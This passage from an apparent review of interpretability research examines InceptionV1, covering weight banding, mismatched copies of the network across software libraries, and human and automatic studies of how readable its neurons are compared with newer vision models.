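Unlike the weights of any other layer, those of nearly all neurons in mixed5b form horizontal stripes. The stripes appear when one compresses each neuron's inputs from the hundreds of channels in the previous layer into three groups and colours them red, green and blue. In most layers, pictures made this way vary from neuron to neuron. Schubert came across the stripes by accident and thought they were a bug. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, found the same stripes in the last convolutional layers of ResNet50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet.

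The suspected cause of the stripes is the averaging step that follows, which discards where in the image anything was. The hypothesis is that the stripes preserve some vertical information before the averaging removes it. AlexNet instead uses a fully connected layer with separate weights for every position, so it doesn't lose this information.

An invented filter with three rows shows how that could work. Its top row has a weight of +1 from a sky feature, its bottom row has a weight of +1 from a grass feature, and the bias is −1. Where sky lies directly above grass, the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In a picture with the grass on top, the sum never exceeds 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 everywhere. The average over the map therefore still distinguishes the two pictures. Without the ReLU, the average would depend only on how much sky and grass there is, ignoring the image's edges. One would expect such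 filters to have horizontal stripes, since photographs usually have a top and a bottom but seldom a meaningful left and right.

Petrov and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified network that reliably produces stripes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Train on photographs turned by 90 degrees | The stripes become vertical |
| Remove the averaging | No stripes, but 49 times as many weights in the final layer, and overfitting |
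| Average each row only, so that vertical position survives | Stripes vanish from the last layer but appear clearly in the one before it |

The 7 × 7 grid multiplies the number of weights in the final layer by 49, from 512 × 1,001 (about half a million) to about 25 million. The result for averaging each row surprised the researchers, and the simple account doesn't explain it, because a network that keeps vertical position shouldn't need stripes anywhere.

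They then trained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch with the first two changes. Rotating the photographs had the expected effect in all three. Removing the pooling step eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19. The usual VGG19 takes the largest value in each 2×2 block at that point instead of averaging the whole map. Its fully connected layers still receive a 7×7 grid of positions, so its stripes probably have another cause.

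The stripes come from the photographs and the architecture together, and they are not unique to InceptionV1. They matter little for the catalogue of early vision, which ends seven layers earlier. Petrov and colleagues said it was unclear whether the stripes are good or bad for a network, and they made no recommendation based on them.

### Several networks with one name

The copy of InceptionV1 a researcher loads can change the results as much as the architecture does. Gorton wanted to make sure she was studying the same network as the Circuits thread, which used TensorFlow, but her experiments ran in PyTorch using Lucent, an adaptation of Lucid. When she compared the two versions, she found that Lucent's version had a slightly different local response normalization step, which significantly changed the model's behaviour.

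This step, common in networks of the time, divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activity of nearby channels:

b[i] = a[i] / (k + α · Σ a[j]²)^β, summed over the channels j close to i.

Such a step is easy to get wrong. PyTorch's built-in version divides α by the number of channels in the sum, unlike TensorFlow's. With k = 1, α = 0.0001, β = 0.5 and eleven channels that each have an activation of 100, TensorFlow's formula divides by √12 (about 3.5) and PyTorch's by √2 (about 1.4), so their outputs differ by a factor of about 2.4. Whether or not this was Lucent's error, a mistake of this type affects every later layer without causing a crash.

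In the discussion of the correction, liv0617 (2024), evidently Gorton's own account, explained that the error was hard to demonstrate because it changed the network without breaking it and PyTorch had no trusted version to compare against. She therefore remade the plots of the ten curve neurons' responses to drawn arcs. The plots made with uncorrected Lucent were very different from the published ones, while those made with the correction matched. This is a good test because the original group had published its plots four years earlier, using different software.

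The GoogLeNet in torchvision, PyTorch's companion library, differs much more. The code in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* applies batch normalization after every convolution and has no local response normalization. The branch that should have 5×5 filters has 3×3 filters, which a comment in the code describes as "a known bug". Based on the layer sizes, this removes about 381,000 weights, or 5% of the network. It also shrinks the receptive field of a neuron in mixed3b from at most 91 pixels wide to at most 59, which is a poor fit for curves with a radius of 60 pixels.

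Torchvision's weights are almost certainly not the ones that the Circuits group studied, although the documentation describes them as "ported from the original paper". A comment in an older version of the code, also published by PyTorch, gives TensorFlow as their source. Google's TF-Slim code, which the blog post *[Model] GoogLeNet* reproduces in full, has the same 3×3 filters as torchvision's model and also lacks local response normalization. Torchvision's copy ranks the right category first for 69.78% of images, close to the 69.81% for OpenVINO's *googlenet-v1-tf*, a converted TensorFlow copy.

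| Copy | Origin | Differences | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid's file | Google's TensorFlow weights, which Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook downloads | The reference copy: 5×5 filters, local response normalization, no batch normalization | *Feature Visualization* and the Circuits thread |
| Caffe copy | A separate training run | Different weights and channel order | The *DeepDream* notebook of 2015 |
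| TF-Slim | Google's later rewrite | Batch normalization, 3×3 filters for 5×5, no local response normalization, shifted layer names | *Branch Specialization*, for the decomposition of early weights; the comparison of first layers |
| torchvision | PyTorch, very probably from TF-Slim's weights | As TF-Slim | PyTorch users who load GoogLeNet by default |
| Lucent | Lucid's weights, converted to PyTorch | Altered local response normalization before the correction | Gorton, with the correction; Bozoukov, who doesn't mention it |

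The layer mixed3b has 480 channels in both torchvision's copy and the original, so both have a neuron 3b:379. The two neurons are unrelated, and only the one in the original is the curve detector. Layer names can also cause confusion, because TF-Slim's Mixed_3b is the layer the Circuits group calls mixed3a.

Bozoukov's study is the one most directly in doubt. He used Lucent in 2025, after Gorton had submitted her correction, but he doesn't say whether his copy included it. *PyTorch + Lucid = Lucent*, the description of a later offshoot of the library, says the original project is apparently abandoned, so one can't assume that the error had been fixed. Features for dogs' legs would probably survive a change in the scale of early activations, but the exact branch percentages and the small circuit he traced are less secure.

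The decomposition in *Branch Specialization* has a milder problem. Voss and colleagues counted curve neurons in the original network but looked for the division between colour and black and white in TF-Slim's version, which has a crisper first layer. The original's untidier filters might divide less cleanly. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov and colleagues label the last layer of their retrained InceptionV1 mixed_5c, a TF-Slim name, so that network may also be TF-Slim's version. This matters less, since the stripes also appear in the original copy.

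None of this affects the Circuits thread's account of the curve detectors, but it could mislead anyone trying to reproduce that work in PyTorch. Before Gorton's correction, a researcher who tested Lucent's InceptionV1 on drawings of arcs would have got plots that disagreed with the published ones, and could reasonably have concluded that the 2020 claims were wrong.

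## Whether InceptionV1 is easier to read than other networks

InceptionV1 has a reputation for being easier to interpret than other vision networks. If it deserves the reputation, methods that worked on it may work less well elsewhere, even on networks with the same features. Its neurons might respond to simpler or more consistent things than the neurons of other networks. Or its neurons might be ordinary, and the images optimized to activate them might be unusually good because researchers spent years tuning the optimization method on this network. Photographs help separate the two explanations, because finding the photographs that activate a neuron most requires no such tuning.

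### Neurons that match named concepts

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared InceptionV1 with four other architectures, using the method that labelled the whisker detector 3b:372 a cat neuron. They merged several labelled image collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to object parts, objects and scenes. For each neuron, they found the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, enlarged the neuron's map to the size of the image, and marked the region above that level. They then compared this region with the region of each concept, across the whole collection:

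overlap = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them).

A neuron counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 0.04. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 detected the most concepts, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Dividing by the number of neurons in the layer puts VGG-16 first. The plain count favours wide layers, and this layer has 256 neurons in AlexNet, 1,024 in InceptionV1 and 2,048 in ResNet-152. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it detected many more concepts, although the network classified photographs about as well as before.

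InceptionV1's fourth place is weak evidence about early vision, the part of the network that the Circuits group knew best, because the ranking was based on the last convolutional layer, mixed5b. The 2017 appendix had called that layer's optimized images mostly nonsensical. The method would also have worked poorly in early vision. Broden merges labels that differ only in position, such as "left" and "top", so ten curve detectors with ten orientations could add at most one concept to a layer's count. None of its six kinds of concept covers a boundary between fine and coarse texture.

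The threshold also penalizes detectors of common things. If a colour covers a fifth of all pixels, even a neuron that detects it perfectly fails the test, because the marked region is only 0.5% of the pixels and the overlap is at most 0.005/0.2 = 0.025. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the automatic labels for AlexNet, 37% of the votes approved them in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. Descriptions written by people got 82% in the first layer and 91% in the fifth.

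Network Dissection showed that single neurons are worth looking at. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which mixes the neurons without losing any information. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts, so individual neurons lined up with nameable concepts far more often than random directions did. Adding batch normalization to AlexNet also lowered the count significantly. They suspected that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its representation during training. The original InceptionV1 has no batch normalization, which may have helped keep its neurons readable, but there appears to be no published comparison of InceptionV1 with and without it.

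### Asking people to choose between two photographs

A neuron can be easy to understand without matching any word in a list. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) devised a test that doesn't need a list. Participants see nine images that activate a neuron very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. They also see two new photographs, one from each extreme, and pick the one that activates the neuron strongly.

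Guessing gives 50%, so raw scores look better than they are. If a participant recognizes the right answer in a share *k* of cases and guesses in the rest, the proportion correct is

p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1.

On this simple model, a score of 80% means that participants recognized the answer 60% of the time.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the test to compare nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The nine also included vision transformers and a ResNet-50 trained on 400 million captioned images. They wanted to know whether larger networks and larger training sets had made neurons easier to understand. One reason to expect this was that superposition, where one neuron represents several features, should be less necessary in a network with more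 neurons. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 neurons, with 30 people judging each neuron, and kept the 76,000 that passed their attention checks.

When the reference images were photographs, participants scored around 80% for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to read than InceptionV1, while ConvNeXt and the transformer were harder to read. Networks that were more accurate, or whose decisions were more like people's, weren't easier to read.

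This is stronger evidence that InceptionV1 is at least as easy to read as its successors than that it is the easiest. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could easily have missed a lead of two or three. They also sampled only neurons in the last layers of each inception module from InceptionV1, following earlier work, but included normalization layers when sampling other convolutional networks. Later results suggest that neurons in normalization layers are a little harder to read, which would give InceptionV1 a slight advantage in the comparison.

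### Scoring 70 million neurons without people

By the researchers' estimate, testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons in this way would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph q and a set of reference images E. The plus signs below mark strongly activating images and the minus signs weakly activating ones. The predicted chance of a correct choice is

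σ( c · { [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)] } ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *c* is a constant that the researchers fitted to 5% of the neurons in the human data.

In an invented example, the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.2 to the weak set, and the other photograph has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. The difference inside the braces is 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5, so the score is above one half. If a neuron's strongest images have nothing visible in common, the four similarities are about equal and the score is close to one half, the same as guessing. A neuron's final score is the average over 20 such tasks.

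Across individual neurons, the automatic scores correlated at 0.80 with the human ones, close to the 0.82 that noise in the human answers allows. As a better check, the researchers picked the 42 untested neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, in both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, and tested them on 236 new participants. People did best on the first group and worst on the second, with results close to the automatic scores, which averaged 0.99 and 0.63 for InceptionV1. Even this network therefore has neurons that people can barely make sense of.

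The researchers then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks, and InceptionV1 ranked first. Network averages ran from about 0.80 to about 0.91, which under the model above means recognizing the answer between 60% and 82% of the time. The strongest neurons scored about the same in every network, and the networks differed mostly in how many low-scoring neurons they had. These scores used photographs as references, so a well-tuned method for generating optimized images can't explain InceptionV1's first place.

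More accurate networks tended to score lower for readability, with a correlation of about −0.54, so accuracy accounts for a little under a third of the variation. InceptionV1, at about 70% on ImageNet, is among the less accurate networks in common use. Readability also fell as accuracy rose during the training of a single network, a ResNet-50. It scored about 0.93 after its first pass through the photographs, higher than any fully trained network on the list. The researchers suggested that a network starts with detectors for simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize. If so, a high readability score may partly reflect how little a network has learned.

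The untrained ResNet-50 also scored above chance. Its neurons appear to depend heavily on colour, and if a neuron happens to respond to green, its top images will look alike. So a high score means that a neuron's top images resemble one another, but doesn't establish that the neuron detects anything the network needs.

Zhou and colleagues had found the opposite relation to accuracy, with more object detectors in networks whose features were better for classifying other collections of photographs. Both measures can be valid and still disagree, because one counts the concepts on Broden's list that a layer detects and the other averages a score over its neurons. Suppose one layer has 2,000 neurons, of which 300 detect different named objects and the rest are hard to read, while another has 500 neurons, most of which respond to some consistent colour, curve or texture. The first layer has the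 higher count and the second has the higher average. InceptionV1 ranks low by the count and high by the average, which fits a network with many neurons for visible patterns and a modest number for whole objects, though differences in the layers tested may explain part of the result.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes other automatic measures, with separate scores for how clear the common theme of a neuron's examples is, whether the examples contain several distinct themes, how similar two concepts are, and how redundant a set of concepts is. User studies compared the first three scores with human perception. Separate scores would help here because a polysemantic neuron and a vague one can both get 0.63 in the two-choice test for different reasons.

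### Choosing by elimination

The two-choice test has a flaw that affects comparisons between networks. If the weak set and the weak photograph both show corn, a participant can pick the other photograph without knowing what the neuron detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how often this works. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32.

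| Network | Score in the 2023 study | Score with uninformative images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | about 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | about 26 points |

Subtracting the second score reverses the order of the two networks. Colin and colleagues did not run the control on InceptionV1, so nobody knows how much of its score comes from elimination. Losing ten points would be enough to move it from the top of the ranking, where the averages span eleven points. The automatic score probably has the same problem, because it also uses the weakly activating images and the researchers checked it against human answers to the same task.

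The evidence for InceptionV1's first place is weaker than the number of neurons suggests, because testing seventy million neurons removes almost all the sampling error but not a bias in the task. The claim that InceptionV1 is at least as readable as most later networks, neuron by neuron, seems well supported. Whether it is the most readable depends on corrections that researchers haven't made.

### Optimized images against photographs

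Borowski and colleagues tested how well feature visualization explains neurons in InceptionV1, where it ought to work best. They compared it with photographs, which they expected to be an easy baseline to beat. Ten people took the two-choice test in a laboratory and got 82% right with optimized reference images and 92% with photographs. If people either recognized the answer or guessed, they recognized it 64% of the time with optimized images and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

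A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ordering, with 72% for optimized images and 91% for photographs. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people. To check whether the published pictures were unrepresentative, the researchers also compared neurons hand-picked as interpretable with neurons drawn at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked neurons, but the difference wasn't significant, so cherry-picking doesn't seem to be a serious problem with the 2017 images.

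One objection is that the task favors photographs, because the two images participants choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably replied that people want to know how neurons behave on natural images. But their reply doesn't address a subtler form of the objection. If a neuron responds to dog fur and its top photographs show dogs on grass, a participant who thinks it detects grass will still pick the right photograph. Participants can therefore succeed with a mistaken explanation, and the task hardly measures whether they can tell that the neuron detects fur rather than grass, which optimized images are supposed to help with.

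In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph changes a neuron's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the neuron more. Someone who understands that a neuron responds to fur should know that covering the grass has little effect.

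| Reference images | Two-choice test, 2020 | Covered-patch test, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimized images | 82% | 67–68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four optimized images | not tested | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | not tested | 66–67% |

Fifty people took part in each condition of the 2021 test, and optimized images helped them no more than any other kind of reference image. The usual advice is to look at optimized images and dataset examples together, but doing so brought no measurable gain. Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, did only 1 to 6 points better than the paid participants. Simply choosing the copy whose main object is still visible gave 63% accuracy without any reference images.

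The test is hard partly for reasons unrelated to feature visualization. The researchers measured a neuron's average activation over the whole image. If a texture detector fires all over a photograph of gravel, covering one square hardly changes its average, so there may be little difference between the two copies to detect. Accuracy tended to rise when covering the two patches had very different effects. The researchers also drew neurons only from the 3×3 and pooling branches, which leaves out the curve detectors of mixed3b, which are all in the 5×5 branch. A square is a crude tool for testing those neurons anyway, since it covers almost their entire receptive field at one position.

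Optimized images are less useful than photographs where correlations help, and equally useful where causes matter. People did better with optimized images than without them in both experiments, so the images do carry information. But neither experiment showed any sign of the special causal insight that was the main argument for making them.

### When the strongest stimulus is misleading

There is also a more basic doubt about learning what a neuron does from the images that activate it most. The 2023 comparison cites a paper by Geirhos and others from the same year, "Don't trust your eyes", as a demonstration that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable. An invented neuron shows how one could fail:

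activation = max(0, F) + 10 · max(0, P),

where F is the strength of a signal for dog fur and P is the strength of some fine pixel pattern that no photograph contains. On photographs P is zero, and the neuron is a plain fur detector. Optimization would find P, because it pays ten times as much, and the resulting image would contain no fur at all.

The pattern would make the neuron fire, but never in the network's normal use. Random shifts during optimization and comparison with dataset examples make this mistake less likely but don't rule it out. The interpretation of the curve detectors is fairly safe because much other evidence supports it, but the mistake is more likely for neurons interpreted mainly from the picture.

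A neuron's strongest activations also reveal little about its ordinary ones, whether the images are photographs or optimized. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their 2023 test on two versions of ResNet-50, but this time participants chose between photographs at about the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme ones. These activations are still unusually strong, but accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with optimized images. The distribution of activations had a single peak and no separate cluster at the top, so the researchers thought the neurons were probably doing the same thing at both levels. Participants had understood little beyond the extremes. The researchers did not repeat this harder test on InceptionV1, but the result is a reason to value the work on 3b:379, which covered the whole range of activations.

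### A recipe tuned on one network

Until 2023, researchers had chosen the settings for optimizing images mainly by looking at results on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues found that these settings didn't carry over to other networks. The two that mattered most were the number of optimization steps and the weight of the penalty that makes several images of one neuron differ from each other. Their best values depended on the network and on the neuron's place in it, and in extreme cases differed between two neurons of the same layer. Using InceptionV1's settings for every network would have unfairly made its images look better than those of other networks.

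They therefore set the number of steps and the penalty weight separately for each neuron. The optimization ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradients no longer shrank. They multiplied the penalty weight by ten until the images activated the neuron less than the best photograph did, then searched backwards for the largest weight at which the images activated it at least as much. One round of this took between 2 and 90 minutes on a GPU.

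InceptionV1 still did well. With optimized images as references, the best of the other networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to pixels. It significantly outperformed every network except InceptionV1. This training had been expected to help, because a network that ignores fine noise gives the optimization fewer meaningless patterns to exploit. But photographs were more useful than optimized images for every network tested.

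Retuning two settings leaves the rest of the recipe as it was after years of adjustment on InceptionV1, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that they could not revisit every choice. Some of InceptionV1's advantage with optimized images may therefore still come from the recipe. But the recipe can't explain why InceptionV1 also did well with photographs, so it is at most part of the explanation.

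The standard recipe fails on vision transformers, producing images with no visible coherence. The method Ghiasi and colleagues adapted for transformers adds large-scale noise to the image during optimization. When Zimmermann and colleagues removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again. They concluded that the noise step amounted to a random search for activating images, and left transformers out of that part of the study.

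In 2023, Fel and others published a different recipe for deeper networks, magnitude constrained optimization (MACO). It constrains the strengths of an image's spatial frequencies, which the 2017 recipe left free to change. Colin and colleagues used MACO images for all six of their transformers. But they showed participants nine photographs and nine heatmaps with each one, so we can't tell from their results how much the optimized image contributed.

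*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces a method called EnergyDPS and compares it with MACO and another recent method in a small test on 100 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features. Four people and two AI models looked at four images per feature without knowing which method had made them, described the common theme, and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. All six rated EnergyDPS higher than the other two methods, which suggests that the newer recipes also had room for improvement. But a clear theme can be the wrong one, and the raters didn't have to predict how a feature would respond to anything, so the 2020 comparison with plain photographs is still the harder test.

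### Features of newer networks

Colin and colleagues designed their 2026 study to avoid both elimination and polysemantic neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of six vision transformers and chose features that mattered for the same 559 photographs in every network. In one task, participants studied a feature and then clicked where they thought it would respond in a new photograph. The researchers scored each click from 0 to 100, with 50 for an average spot. In another task, participants described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how closely the descriptions agreed.

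| Network | What it learned from | Clicking score | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

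The features of all four newer models were harder to understand than those of ViT-B, a network in the same size class that was trained on labels. InceptionV1 was also trained on labels, so its training places it in the more readable group, though its architecture does not. The test may favour that group somewhat, because the autoencoders were trained on ImageNet, a collection organized by category, and the test images came from it too.

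People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last in both tasks. This is a reason to doubt networks' reputations, including InceptionV1's, because researchers usually judge a network by looking at pictures of its features and finding that they make sense.

The property that best predicted readability was how concentrated a feature's response is within the image. Colin and colleagues measured it on heatmaps with *n* pixels as

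H = (√n − Σ|x| / √(Σx²)) / (√n − 1).

With four equal pixels, the fraction in the numerator is 4/2 = 2, the same as √n, and H is 0. With all the activity in one pixel, H is 1. Across the six models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score. ImageNet accuracy had no significant correlation with it, although six models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

This is a plausible reason why early InceptionV1 neurons might be easy to read. Their receptive fields are small, so a strong response always comes from a small part of the image, whereas a transformer's patch can collect information from the whole image. However, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar effect among the 767 neurons of their 2023 study and found no reliable link between how localized a neuron's activation was and how well people understood it. The two results could both be right, because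 one analysis compares the averages of six transformers and the other compares single neurons across nine mixed networks. Testing early InceptionV1 neurons with the clicking task would check the explanation directly. It would also give the network its first human score from a task that people can't solve by elimination.
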